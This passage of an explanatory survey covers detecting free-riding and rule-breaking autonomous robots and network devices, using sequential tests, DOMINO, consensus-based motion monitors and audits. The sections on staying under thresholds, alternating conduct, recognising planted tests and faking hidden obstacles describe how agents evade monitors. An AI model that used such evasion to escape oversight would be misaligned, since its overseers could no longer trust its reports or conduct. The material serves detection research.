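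A free-rider that does most of its work is much harder to find. The table shows the scores and the average number of checks for three free-riders, with the same limits and no allowance for overshoot. In each row, the firms have designed the test for that free-rider.

| Scans the free-rider completes | Missed scan adds | Completed scan subtracts | Average checks to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.08 | 0.46 | 8 |
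| 80% | 1.39 | 0.17 | 30 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.05 | 200 |

### Separating faults from free-riding

The score depends only on how many scans are missing, so it can't distinguish a robot whose broken scanner misses 40 per cent from the free-rider. A network outage can look even worse, because a robot that scans every ten minutes and loses its connection for half an hour misses three scans in a row. Its score reaches 6.24, and the firms accuse an honest robot. The test's guarantees hold only if the checks are independent, and an outage breaks that condition. The firms could space their checks hours apart, or count all the misses in one outage as a single miss.

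They could also compare D's robots with others that faced the same conditions. If every robot in the east corridor missed its noon scan, the corridor's network is probably the cause, but that is less likely if only D's robots missed it.

The timing of the misses can help too. Suppose a broken scanner fails 40 per cent of the time at any hour, while a free-rider skips 70 per cent of its scans when deliveries are busy and 10 per cent when they are quiet. If half the checks fall in busy periods, both miss 40 per cent overall, but the firms can run Wald's test again to compare free-riding with a fault. A miss in a busy period adds ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56, and a miss in a quiet one subtracts 1.39. At the same error rates, the firms would need about 20 checks to tell the two apart.

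This second test works only if they have described the fault correctly. A weak battery might also fail mostly in busy periods, when the motors work hardest. The pattern would then justify inspecting the robot, but it would be poor evidence that D intended to skip the scans.

### How many findings are wrong

If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest robots, far more than 1 per cent of the robots it flags can be honest. Suppose 1 robot in 20 free-rides and the firms test 2,000 robots. The test flags 95 of the 100 free-riders and 19 of the 1,900 honest robots, so 19 of the 114 flagged robots, or 1 in 6, are honest. If only 1 robot in 200 free-rides, about two-thirds of the flagged robots are honest. The share of flagged robots that are honest therefore depends as much on the share of free-riders in the building, called the *base rate*, as on the test's accuracy.

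The number of checks rises slowly as the firms demand stronger evidence. Reducing false accusations from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the upper limit from 4.55 to 6.86, and the average number of checks needed to find a 60 per cent free-rider from about 8 to about 11. If 1 machine in 20 is a free-rider, about 1 finding in 50 would be wrong at the 0.1 per cent rate. A false-accusation rate of one in a million would require about 23 checks. A firm facing a fine or expulsion has good reason to insist on the stricter limit.

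Repeated testing creates more chances for error. Cárdenas, Radosavac and Baras (2007), in *Performance Comparison of Detection Schemes for MAC Layer Misbehavior*, studied Wi-Fi monitors that restart the test whenever they clear a device. The average number of checks between false alarms is then the average number of checks in one test of an honest device, divided by the test's false-alarm rate. In their simulations of a busy network, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produced roughly 700 false alarms a minute.

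Robots produce checks much more slowly. With a at 1 per cent and about 9 checks per test, an honest robot in the shopping centre would face a false accusation about every 875 checks, or every 2.4 years if the firms check each robot once a day. But the building has 20 robots, and if 19 are honest, the firms would wrongly accuse one of them about every 46 days.

### Why incidents identify guards poorly

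Firms that preferred to judge guards by the number of thefts and accidents could need more than 18 years to establish that one was idle. Suppose the centre averages one incident a month when all five firms' guards patrol, and 1.2 when one of them stays idle. If incidents occur independently, a month with k incidents adds k × ln 1.2 − 0.2 to the score. With an idle guard, the score rises by an average of 1.2 × 0.182 − 0.2, or about 0.019, a month. At the same error rates, the firms would need about 220 months of data.

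They still wouldn't know who, however long they waited, because an idle guard from any firm would produce the same monthly total.

Firms can identify an idle guard sooner if they record where each incident happens. Suppose each guard has its own area, with 0.2 incidents a month if the guard is working and 0.4 if it is idle. The firms can then test each area separately and identify an idle guard after about 54 months, which is much better than 220 months but still four and a half years.

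Larger groups make the total less informative. If one idle guard among twenty raises incidents from 1.0 to 1.05 a month, the test on the total needs about 3,400 months of data. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) similarly concludes that when an employer sees only a team's joint output, a small team can have a more efficient incentive contract than a large one.

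### Holmstrom's result on teams

The firms might be able to write a contract that makes everyone work without identifying the idle machine. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed this problem for human teams and found that preventing free-riding may require a payment scheme that does not balance the budget, meaning that the members' payments do not add up to what the team produced.

The daily scans show why. Each firm gives up 1 unit to scan for an hour and adds 3 to the common benefit, so five hours produce 15 and four produce 12. Suppose the firms can see only the total and divide all of it by some rule. A firm will choose to scan only if its own share falls by at least 1 when the total falls from 15 to 12. For all five to scan, their combined shares must therefore fall by at least 5. But the total falls by only 3, so no rule can get all five to scan.

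An outsider can solve the problem in principle. Suppose each firm must pay the landlord 0.5 whenever the total falls below 15. D would save 0.4 by skipping its hour but lose 0.5, so it scans. If the landlord split the money equally among the firms, D would get its 0.5 back and skip again.

This arrangement also punishes four firms for the fifth one's conduct. If bad luck or a broken robot reduces the total, all five pay even though nobody did anything wrong. The landlord profits from every shortfall, which gives it a reason to tolerate or even cause them. Rival firms would probably find such a contract hard to accept.

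Better measurement is another possible solution. *Joint Production in Teams*, a later economics discussion paper, extends Holmstrom's problem to output with several separately measured parts. Efficient contracts that balance the budget generally exist if the number of parts is greater than the total number of separate choices the members make divided by n − 1, where n is the number of members. If five firms each choose only their hours, the threshold is 5/4, so two parts could be enough. However, the firms would still have to estimate those parts from rare and noisy incidents, which took 54 months in the guarding example.

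Holmstrom also found that the value of extra monitoring depends on whether it is informative. In the shopping centre, evidence of effort is far more informative than incident counts. The firms could gather this evidence by planting test hazards, such as a harmless marked mat on one robot's stretch of floor. They would know where the mat is and when the robot should have reported it. If an honest robot reports 95 per cent of the mats and a free-rider 60 per cent, about 8 mats are enough to tell them apart, by the earlier calculation. Each mat tests a particular robot, so the firms would also know which robot's work is missing.

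A dirty camera can also cause a robot to miss a mat. If other evidence shows that the robot passed the mat at the right time, the firms should inspect the camera before they accuse the operator.

### DOMINO and the Wi-Fi queue

Wi-Fi engineers faced a similar problem two decades ago. Devices at a hotspot share one radio channel, and only one can successfully transmit at a time. Before sending, each device waits for a random number of short time slots. A device that secretly draws its waits from a smaller range gets more airtime and leaves less for the others. *DOMINO* (Raya, Hubaux and Aad, 2004) showed that a minor change to a network adapter's driver was enough to do this.

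DOMINO is a program for a hotspot's access point, the radio station through which all the devices connect. It monitors the traffic and needs no changes to the devices. The 2004 version runs six tests.

| What the access point measures | When it suspects a device |
|---|---|
| Repeated transmissions | The device repeats far fewer than the others, perhaps because it is jamming theirs |
| The compulsory pause before sending | The device starts before the pause ends |
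| The time for which a device reserves the channel | The device reserves much longer than it uses |
| The longest wait in a sample | The longest wait is under half the normal range |
| The average total wait between a device's transmissions | The average is below 90% of the expected value |
| The average wait when no other device transmits in between | The average is below 90% of the expected value |

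For the last two tests, the expected value normally comes from the access point's own waits on the same channel. In the simulations, DOMINO assessed each device every ten seconds, adding one to a counter after a suspicious period and subtracting one after a clean period. It treated the device as a cheat once the counter passed three, which took at least 40 seconds. The counter gives a briefly unlucky device a chance to recover.

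Raya and colleagues simulated eight devices, one of them a cheat, with two kinds of traffic. The test of total waits worked well when devices sent a constant stream of data, but found almost nothing during file transfers, because the access point cannot distinguish the pauses in those transfers from honest waiting. The test of uninterrupted waits worked for file transfers but was useless for constant streams.

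The paper graphs its detection and error rates without stating the values, and describes the combined error rate as very low. Cárdenas and colleagues later derived a formula that can be used to estimate part of that rate. Suppose an honest device picks each wait at random from 0 to 31 slots, with every length equally likely. Over 350 waits, which the DOMINO researchers considered a realistic number for ten seconds, its average wait falls below 90 per cent of the expected value about once in 1,200 periods. Over ten waits, that happens about 30 per cent of the time. These figures ignore collisions and signals that the access point detects but another device doesn't, both of which can cause errors in the monitor's results.

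DOMINO also describes a small prototype built from four laptops, which acted as a cheat, an honest sender, an access point and a monitor. The cheat got more data through as it shortened its waits, and the monitor detected the shorter waits. This is evidence that the method can work, though it comes from a much simpler setting than a building full of robots.

### What later Wi-Fi research added

In *DOMINO* (2006), a longer article with the same main title, Raya, Aad and colleagues explained why they didn't simply look for the devices that received the most data. A video stream uses more data than a phone call, and one device with a poor signal can slow down all the others. Data received is like the centre's monthly incidents in that it matters to users but depends on too much besides cheating.

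The 2006 article also describes a test for cheats that jam messages meant for another device and then send false receipts so that the access point doesn't resend the messages. The access point can send dummy messages to a device that doesn't exist. If a receipt comes back, somebody is cheating. Raya and colleagues estimated that sending dummies 5 to 10 per cent of the time could be enough. The receipt doesn't identify the cheat, so the access point must then observe for longer to see which device benefits.

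Cheats can learn to recognise planted tests. A cheat might list the addresses that never reply and ignore messages sent to them, so the researchers proposed that the access point also fake some replies. The dummy traffic had to be as heavy as the traffic a cheat would want to attack. The firms in the shopping centre would likewise have to vary their mats, or D's software could learn to report only mats.

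A newer version of the Wi-Fi standard gave some kinds of traffic priority, so honest devices no longer all had the same expected wait. *Real-Time Misbehavior Detection in IEEE 802.11e Based WLANs* (2014) reports that detectors based on equal shares could not detect certain kinds of cheating under these rules, and proposes a new detector. The shopping centre would have the same problem if cleaning robots had to scan more often than delivery robots, so the firms would need to set an expected rate for each type before testing any robot. Later research on the underlying measurements includes *CWmin Estimation and Collision Identification in Wi-Fi Systems* (2021), which concerns how to estimate the range from which a device draws its waits.

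### Staying just under the threshold

If the threshold is fixed, a cheat can work out how much it can skip without being caught. Suppose the centre requires each robot to complete 90 per cent of its scans every month. A robot that scans every ten minutes should make 4,320 scans in a 30-day month. If D sets its robot to complete 91 per cent, the robot skips about 170 more scans than an honest one and still passes.

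DOMINO has the same weakness, since a device whose average wait is 91 per cent of the expected value usually adds nothing to the counter. Raya and colleagues thought cheats would struggle to exploit this because they wouldn't know the thresholds, but recognised that it might be easier if administrators kept the default settings. Secrecy would be harder to maintain in the shopping centre because the firms would probably negotiate the threshold together, so every potential cheat would know it.

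Wald's test can miss a careful cheat too. If the firms design it for a robot that completes 60 per cent, any robot that completes more than about 82 per cent lowers its score on average. They would clear a robot that completes 90 per cent in more than nine tests out of ten. Restarting the test after every clearance helps, because the firms would then accuse the 90 per cent robot after about 150 checks on average, and an honest robot after about 875.

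Cárdenas and colleagues designed their test for the worst case, a cheat with all the monitor's information. The cheat decides how much airtime to take, then chooses the pattern of waits that delays detection longest. An honest device chooses each wait x from 0 to W with equal probability. The hardest cheat to detect chooses x with probability proportional to r<sup>x</sup>, where r is slightly below 1 for mild cheating and smaller for severe cheating. It still uses every length of wait, but short ones more often.

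The researchers showed that if Wald's test is designed against this pattern, it finds a cheat using any other pattern at least as quickly on average, provided that the cheat takes at least as much airtime. This guarantee doesn't cover cheats that take less airtime, so the monitor must still decide how much cheating is worth finding.

For continuous monitoring, Cárdenas and colleagues also proposed a *cumulative sum* test, which keeps small shortfalls that DOMINO's counter would discard. In the Wi-Fi study, it performed better than DOMINO. The firms could keep a similar score for each robot, adding 1 for every missed scan and subtracting 0.07 after every check, but never letting the score fall below zero. An honest robot that misses 5 per cent of its scans loses 0.02 per check on average, so its score usually stays low. D's robot, which misses 9 per cent, gains 0.02 per check on average and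 eventually reaches any alarm level the firms choose. A higher alarm level reduces false accusations but delays detection.

Randomising the threshold removes the safe level in a different way. Suppose the firms draw each month's threshold after the month ends, with every value from 85 to 93 per cent equally likely. D's robot at 91 per cent would fail about one month in four. An honest robot at 95 per cent would almost never fail, because over 4,320 independent scans luck normally changes its result by less than one percentage point. D could still be fairly safe by completing 94 per cent of its scans, but it would save much less. The firms would have to agree to the draw beforehand, since the same conduct could pass in May and fail in June.

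Small shortfalls also take so long to detect that they can add up to more than large ones. If the firms check every scan with a test designed for the cheat in question, a robot that completes 60 per cent of its scans skips about 3 more than an honest robot before they catch it, while one that completes 90 per cent skips about 10 more.

A cheat can also alternate between good and bad conduct. In *Detecting and Isolating Inconsistently Behaving Agents using an Intelligent Control Loop*, Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues simulated a network of computers that process each other's work. "Cunning Agents" worked honestly until their average rating reached an upper threshold, then exploited the others until their average fell to a lower threshold. Their average always looked acceptable, so the researchers measured how much the individual ratings varied. Honest agents averaged almost 1.00 on a consistency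 score, while Cunning Agents averaged 0.06.

In the simulations, 100 honest agents shared the network with 50 Cunning Agents. At first, an agent that refused a job received a bad rating, even if the job came from a Cunning Agent. When the researchers let agents refuse jobs from inconsistent partners without that penalty, the Cunning Agents eventually did no better than they would have alone. But a robot with a loose battery connector could also alternate between good weeks and bad ones, so a low consistency score would be a reason to inspect a robot's battery as well as its software.

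## How can robots catch a neighbour that breaks the rules of movement?

A robot's movement can reveal a violation within seconds, whereas tests for missed scans need many observations. *Decentralized Intrusion Detection For Secure Cooperative Multi–Agent Systems* (Fagiolini, Valenti and colleagues, 2007) proposed that every robot run a local monitor to check its neighbours' movements against the common rules, using only the information available nearby. Researchers at the University of Pisa and their partners have since extended the idea, mainly by letting monitors with partial views combine their observations.

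### Traffic rules as hybrid automata

A monitor needs a rulebook that a computer can run. Bicchi and colleagues wrote theirs as *hybrid automata*. An automaton is a list of states with conditions for switching between them. A hybrid automaton also has equations for how the robot moves in each state.

A give-way rule for the corridors of the shopping centre needs only two states, "go" and "give way". Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi (2011), in *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots*, used these equations for forklifts in a warehouse, where v is the speed and v<sub>max</sub> the top speed:

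go: dv/dt = μ(v<sub>max</sub> − v)

give way: dv/dt = −μv

The constant μ sets how sharply the robot speeds up and brakes. The rulebook also defines a region ahead of the robot and to its right. The automaton stays in "give way" while another robot is in that region and switches to "go" once the region is empty.

The general model consists of four functions:

e<sub>i</sub> = d<sub>i</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>, N<sub>i</sub>)

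σ<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> = δ<sub>i</sub>(σ<sub>i</sub>, e<sub>i</sub>)

u<sub>i</sub> = g<sub>i</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>, σ<sub>i</sub>)

dq<sub>i</sub>/dt = f<sub>i</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>)

The detector d<sub>i</sub> turns the robot's configuration q<sub>i</sub> and those of its neighbours N<sub>i</sub> into yes-or-no answers e<sub>i</sub>, such as "right-hand region occupied". The automaton δ<sub>i</sub> uses these answers to choose the next manoeuvre, σ<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>. The controller g<sub>i</sub> turns the manoeuvre into motor commands u<sub>i</sub>, and f<sub>i</sub> gives the resulting motion. Together they make up H<sub>i</sub>, the model a robot must comply with.

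Software can generate the monitor from the rulebook, so if the five firms agreed on a new traffic rule, nobody would have to design a new monitor for it.

### What one monitor can decide

Suppose firm B's delivery robot approaches a crossing at its top speed of 1 metre per second, and μ is 1 per second. A robot from firm C follows it and measures its position and speed. Over the next second, a robot in "go" covers 1.00 metre and a robot in "give way" covers 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.63 metres. C's monitor calculates both paths, discards any ruled out by what C's robot can see, and compares the rest with B's actual path. A path matches if it stays within a set tolerance of B's, say 10 centimetres, for the whole second.

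| What C sees in B's right-hand region | What B may do | Verdict if B covers 1.00 m | Verdict if B covers 0.63 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole region, empty | Go | Cooperative | Uncooperative |
| Another robot | Give way | Uncooperative | Cooperative |
| Part of the region, with no robot in it | Either | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The verdict is "uncooperative" when no permitted path fits what B did. It is "cooperative" when exactly one path fits and nothing in the hidden area could change that. Otherwise it is "uncertain". In the last row, B should brake if a robot is in the area C can't see, and carry on otherwise.

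Even when the monitor can't tell whether B is following the rule, it can use B's behaviour to infer what is in the hidden part of the region. Assuming B is following the rule, there must be a robot there if B brakes, and the hidden part must be empty if B carries on. The monitor records these conclusions on an *occupancy map* of B's surroundings. In one simulation by Bicchi and colleagues, a car inferred the presence of another car it couldn't see after a third car slowed down.

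B can exploit this reasoning by acting as if an unseen robot were in its way. Fagiolini and colleagues worked through a case in which a forklift with no neighbours drives normally for two observation periods, then brakes as though a second forklift were approaching from its right. A monitor that sees only part of the region cannot rule out the second forklift. In the shopping centre, B's robot could hold up C's at every blind crossing, and C's monitor would return "uncertain" each time.

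C could still count how often B brakes at blind crossings. Suppose a robot really is hidden at one blind crossing in ten, but B brakes at four in ten. By Wald's test, with the error rates used earlier for missed scans, C would need about 13 crossings to tell B from an honest robot. The Pisa verdicts depend on finding another robot with a better view and don't include a count of this kind.

The tolerance also lets B deviate slightly from the rules without being caught. Under these equations, "go" and "give way" lead to positions 37 centimetres apart after one second, whatever the starting speed, so a tolerance of 10 centimetres is small enough to tell them apart easily. But the monitor starts each period afresh from B's measured position and speed, so small deviations never add up. If the monitor compares only positions, B could cruise at 0.73 metres per second indefinitely and pass every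 check. A fixed threshold for missed scans has the same weakness, and the firms could deal with this one in the same way, by keeping a running total of the deviations.

### Pooling partial views

Suppose B brakes at the crossing, and its right-hand region covers the first 6 metres of a side corridor. C's robot can see that the first 3 metres are empty, so any robot that would justify B's braking must be between 3 and 6 metres away. A robot from firm A, farther along the side corridor, can see that everything beyond 2 metres is empty, so on its evidence any such robot must be within the first 2 metres. Neither monitor can rule out such a robot alone, but once they exchange maps, the combined maps show that the whole region was empty and B had nothing to give way to.

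In *set-valued consensus*, each monitor repeatedly sends its neighbours a map of the places where an unseen robot could be, and keeps only the places that appear on every map it has received. Combining the maps can produce a conclusive verdict even when every monitor is uncertain, because the maps contain the evidence behind the monitors' individual verdicts. Exchanging only verdicts would be simpler, but *Consensus–based Distributed Intrusion Detection for Multi–Robot Systems* (Fagiolini, Pellinacci and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that if every monitor is uncertain, this usually leaves them all uncertain.

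The Pisa group proved that the monitors will agree. Let U<sub>h</sub> be the map that monitor h starts with, and X<sub>h</sub>(k) its map after k rounds of messages. In each round, every monitor merges its own map with those of the monitors it can reach directly, using a function F. With n monitors, all of them arrive at

X* = F(U<sub>1</sub>, …, U<sub>n</sub>)

which is the map that a central computer would produce if it received all the initial maps at once.

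The theorem requires a connected network, in which a message can travel from any monitor to any other, directly or through other monitors. The links must work in both directions and stay the same throughout. F must be commutative and associative, so the order of merging doesn't matter. It must also be *idempotent*, which means that merging a map with itself changes nothing. Addition lacks this property, so a report that arrived by two routes would count twice. Intersection has all three properties.

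The number of rounds is at most the *diameter* of the network, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two monitors farthest apart. After one round, each monitor has merged the maps of the monitors one link away, and after k rounds, the maps of all monitors within k links. Once k equals the diameter, every monitor has merged every map.

In the corridor, suppose A and C are out of radio range of each other but can both reach a robot from firm E, which saw B brake but can't see into the side corridor. After the first round, E has both maps and finds no position left. A and C learn this in the second round. Two rounds is the most this could take, because the radio network has a diameter of 2.

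The group's highway simulation used a longer chain. The rules required each car to drive in the rightmost free lane, overtake only on the left, and move back to the right as soon as there was room. Car 1 stayed in the second lane although the lane on its right was free. Cars 2, 3, 4 and 5 watched car 1, but none could see all of its surroundings, so each could explain its behaviour by a hidden car in the right-hand lane. The four observers could exchange messages only with their neighbours in the chain 5-2-3-4, which has a diameter of 3. According to Bicchi and colleagues, cars 2 and 3 detected the misbehaviour after two rounds, and cars 4 and 5 after three.

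That is what the theorem predicts, since cars 2 and 3 are within two links of everyone else. The simulation illustrates the proof but gives little indication of how often robots in a busy building would reach a verdict. Fagiolini and colleagues acknowledged that in some arrangements no exchange of messages can distinguish a cooperative robot from an uncooperative one. For example, if no robot can see a corner of the side corridor, that corner stays on every map.

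Assuming that the network stays fixed is also an idealisation. If the robots exchange maps five times a second, three rounds take 0.6 seconds, and the links will often last that long. But if a closing fire door splits the network, the monitors on each side can combine only the maps from their side, and the two groups may reach different conclusions about B.

### Detection rates in a simulated warehouse

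The best figures on how often the method succeeds come from *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Industrial Cooperative Robotic Systems* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2014), which simulated forklifts in a warehouse. Only one forklift at a time could occupy each cell of the floor. Several could share longer stretches, such as narrow passages, but only when travelling in the same direction. The researchers generated starting positions and routes at random, discarded runs in which no routes conflicted, and programmed one forklift in each run to stop wrongly as it entered a shared cell or stretch. When a monitor was uncertain whether a forklift had broken the rules, it treated the forklift as obeying them.

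| Monitors | Detections without communication | False negatives without communication | Detections with communication | False negatives with communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 78.3% | 23.2% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 81.2% | 48.7% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 80.7% | 66.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 29.9% | 75.9% | 75.8% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 76.6% | 89.3% | 12.5% |
| More than 6 | about 34% | about 79% | about 93% | about 7% |

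Six monitors that worked alone detected the offender in a third of the runs, while six that exchanged maps detected it in nearly nine out of ten. Without communication, adding monitors beyond six hardly helped, because other forklifts blocked their view.

The detections and false negatives often don't add up to 100 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs or a rate of false accusations. A firm would want to know that rate before letting its competitors' robots judge its own. The simulations also covered only one kind of misbehaviour, the wrongful stop.

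The rows for two and three monitors may matter most for the shopping centre, because its 20 robots are spread over several floors and often only two or three will be near a blocked crossing. If the warehouse figures applied there and rival firms exchanged their maps, those robots would catch a wrongful stop between a quarter and half of the time.

### Monitors that lie

Intersecting the maps makes the method vulnerable to a single false one. Suppose B brakes for a real robot in the side corridor, and E falsely reports that the whole corridor is empty. E's map removes that robot's position from everyone else's, and all the monitors then find B uncooperative. A false report can also protect a cheat. If B blocks the crossing for no reason and claims to see a robot coming, a monitor that believes B will clear B of wrongdoing.

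*Tolerating Malicious Monitors in Detecting Misbehaving Robots* (Bicchi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to catch rule-breakers even when some of the robots watching them lie. Each robot regularly broadcasts the positions of all the robots it can see. A monitor always trusts its own sensors over a message, and it accepts a reported position for a robot it can't see only if the report passes two tests. First, the robot must have been physically able to get there from its last accepted position in the time available. Second, at least m + 1 reports must agree, where m is the number of liars the system is designed to withstand, so m liars can't meet the threshold on their own even if they all tell the same story.

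Their example uses the highway again, with m set to 1. Car 3 stays in the wrong lane and invents a sixth car to justify staying there. Car 2 can't see car 5, but it accepts car 5's position once cars 4 and 5 have both reported it. Only car 3 ever reports the sixth car, so car 2 never accepts it, and the excuse fails. The researchers called these simulation results preliminary. They also listed omitting a real neighbour among the possible lies, but didn't test it in this example.

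The protection assumes that every message arrives and that the recipient can verify who sent it. Honest robots must form a majority around any given robot, and at least m + 1 of them must be in view of it. The robots must also send messages often enough. If they travel at up to 1 metre per second and the rules can tolerate a position error of 20 centimetres, each must broadcast at least five times a second.

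The value of m is harder to choose when the robots belong to competing firms. The method counts individual liars, but firm B's four robots run B's software and serve B's interests, so one decision at B could make all four lie together. To guard against that, the other firms would have to set m to 4 and require five matching reports for every position. Five honest robots will seldom see the same stretch of side corridor at once. The firms could instead count each firm as a single witness and require matching reports from only two firms, as long as no two firms collude.

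The group's later papers did not build this protection into the main method. Those from 2010, 2011 and 2015 all assume that robots exchange correct information. Fagiolini and colleagues suggested that trusted software platforms could guarantee correct messages. They left for further study how to detect robots that both break the movement rules and lie about it. This case matters most for rival firms, since a firm that programs its robot to block a corridor also has good reason to make it lie.

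### From maps to yes-or-no answers

Sharing maps takes a lot of bandwidth, and a simpler exchange is sometimes enough. In *Distributed Motion Misbehavior Detection in Teams of Heterogeneous Aerial Robots* (2015), Martini, Di Baccio and colleagues had the monitors exchange only answers to questions such as "is there an aircraft in this sector?" A monitor that can see the whole sector keeps its own answer. The others switch to "yes" if any monitor they are in direct contact with answers "yes". If the network is connected and at least one monitor sees each sector in full, all the monitors reach the right answers. This takes no more rounds of messages than the number of hops between the two monitors farthest apart in the network.

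The last condition isn't met when monitors together cover a region but none sees all of it. In the side corridor, for example, C saw the first 3 metres and A saw everything beyond 2. Robots can combine partial views like these by sharing maps, but not by sharing only yes-or-no answers. If the firms ignored the condition, every monitor could keep answering "no" about a sector that none of them had fully seen, and a robot that had correctly braked for a hidden neighbour would appear to have broken the rules.

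Martini and colleagues tested the method with two simulated aircraft and two real ones, which were small electric planes with maximum take-off weights of 5.5 and 3 kilograms. All four were supposed to turn right if they detected a possible collision. The heavier plane kept flying at full speed when it should have turned to avoid one of the simulated aircraft. The monitors on the other three agreed that it was uncooperative, and the second real plane raised an alarm.

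The test on real planes was an advance on simulated cars because the planes had imperfect sensors and flew in wind. But the paper describes only one violation and gives no detection or error rates. Every aircraft could communicate directly with every other, so the test didn't show whether consensus works through intermediate robots. The researchers also list wind as a cause of misbehaviour, so a plane blown off course can get the same verdict as one whose operator has tampered with it.

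### The 2024 paper and related research

Fagiolini, Dini and colleagues (2024) brought this work together in *Distributed misbehavior monitors for socially organized autonomous systems*, published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research*. The paper combines the local monitor with set-valued consensus, provides a single formal framework for describing the rules of many kinds of system, and adds a tool that generates the monitors' code. It demonstrates the technique on self-driving cars, autonomous forklifts and distributed power plants. The power plant example suggests that firms might also be able to monitor rules unrelated to traffic, provided that what each machine should do depends on the presence or absence of its neighbours.

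The Pisa method leaves open whether a vehicle can trust its own measurements. If C's sensors place B's robot half a metre from its true position, C's monitor may accuse an honest neighbour. *Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation of Sensor Attacks* (Huisman, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in cars that follow one another automatically. The system has several versions of the same controller, each using a different subset of the car's sensors. When the data are sound, all the versions produce the same command, so a disagreement indicates that somebody has injected false data.

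Doostmohammadian and Rabiee (2026) used a network of vehicles for a similar purpose in *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems*. The vehicles jointly track human-driven cars in mixed traffic, although each measures only part of what it needs. Each then compares its measurements with the shared estimate, and a large enough difference suggests a faulty sensor or an attack. Neither paper addresses whether a neighbour is breaking a rule, but a firm accused by C's monitor could reasonably demand a check like one of these on C's sensors.

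### Robots that don't fit the rulebook

The monitor's classification can only be as accurate as its model of the neighbour. Suppose B's robot carries a full load and brakes more gently than usual, with μ at 0.5 instead of 1. It correctly gives way, but covers 0.79 metres in the first second. The model used by C's monitor predicts either 0.63 or 1.00 metres. Neither matches, so the monitor classifies the robot as "uncooperative". To avoid such errors, B would have to publish how its robot accelerates and brakes at every load, or the firms would have to agree on a range of permitted values, though a wider range would let more cheating go undetected.

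A robot that follows different rules causes a similar difficulty. A cautious delivery robot that stops at every crossing endangers nobody, but it breaks a rule that says to go when the way is clear. Bicchi and colleagues proposed that robots first work out a neighbour's "species", meaning which rulebook it follows. In their simulation, some cars obeyed left-hand traffic rules, others right-hand rules, and emergency vehicles could use both. The cars around an emergency vehicle ruled out the left-hand rulebook when it overtook on the left, then the right-hand one when it later overtook on the right.

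Only one of the three cars then identified it as an emergency vehicle. The second couldn't rule out an unknown species, and the third had lost sight of it. The classifier also needs a model of every species in advance. If a visitor brought in a robot that nobody had described, the others would have to build a model by watching it, which the researchers considered a much harder problem.

A violation may also be a sign that the rule is bad. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) proposed monitoring behaviour separately from assessing what kind of disobedience occurred. Their design penalises some violations but also records them as reasons to reform the rule, while it penalises trolls without giving them a say in reform. If cautious robots from three firms all stop at the same blind crossing, the firms should probably change the rule there.

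Machine learning makes the common rules harder to write. A neural network that has learned to steer through crowds has no internal states called "go" and "give way", so no automaton describes how it chooses its movements. A monitor can still check the robot's path against the common rules, because it doesn't need to know how the network works. But the network might slow down a little at a blind corner and cover 0.8 metres, which could be the safest choice but match neither permitted path. The firms could publish limits on speed and distance instead of exact manoeuvres, and each firm could add a conventional program that overrides its network at those limits. The Pisa group's tests on highways, in the warehouse and in the air all used explicitly programmed rules, so they don't show how well this would work.

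### Correct movement without the work

Firm D's robot could give way at every crossing and keep to its lane, but drive its whole round with the hazard scanner switched off. Every monitor in the building would correctly classify it as cooperative, because it obeys the rules of movement.

The firms could turn part of the duty into a traffic rule, for example by requiring each robot to pass within 2 metres of every marked point on its stretch once every ten minutes. Nearby robots could then report one that skipped its round. This would make free-riding less attractive, since D would still spend battery charge and time on the journey and avoid only the scan itself. But the other robots can't tell from D's path whether its scanner was on, or whether the "all clear" it posted afterwards was true.

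## How are false reports of work or information caught?

Firm D's false "all clear" doesn't show in its robot's movements, so the other firms have to check the report against evidence that D doesn't control. Ham and Agha (2008), in *A Robust Audit Mechanism to Prevent Malicious Behaviors in Multi-robot Systems*, studied robots that each tried to maximise a payoff based on the resources they used and the contribution they made. No central system monitored the robots, so each reported its own contribution and could earn more by exaggerating it.

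Ham and Agha's *ARA* (2005) adds an audit to earlier work on free-riding in peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers exchange files directly. The audit uses a formula to score each user's contributions and a scheme to check that the scores are genuine.

Work is easiest to audit when it involves two parties, because both can keep a record. Suppose the five firms pay one another for hazard warnings, and firm B claims that its robots sent firm A's robots 50 warnings last week. If A's robots recorded only 30, an auditor comparing the lists will find 20 unmatched claims. But A would save money by deleting warnings it received, so the mismatch doesn't show which firm is lying. B could protect itself by getting a signed receipt for every warning.

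The firms could also publish their records. Ngan, Wallach and Druschel showed that requiring participants in a network of computers that share storage space to publish records others can audit gives them a financial reason to report their usage truthfully. In their simulations, the audits added little traffic, even in large networks.

A robot's scan of a corridor has no recipient who can confirm it was done, so to audit it the firms need other evidence, such as a lift's log, security camera footage or a check by a second robot sent down the same corridor.

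Ham (2009), in *Market-Based Coordination and Auditing Mechanisms for Self-Interested Multi-Robot Systems*, reported that the audit could detect cheating with high probability and without excessive communication. Each robot could adjust the balance between detection and communication as conditions changed. Honest contribution was evolutionarily stable, and in simulations it became the dominant strategy even when few robots started with it. Ham tested the task-allocation method on physical robots, but evaluated the audit only mathematically and in simulation.

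### How many reports to check

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many reports the auditor checks and how many of them are false. Suppose D posts n false reports, and the auditor checks each report with probability p. The auditor misses all the false ones with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If the auditor checks 5 per cent of reports, D has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once over 20 false reports and a 95 per cent chance over 60.

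| Share of reports checked | 1 false report | 5 false reports | 20 false reports | 60 false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
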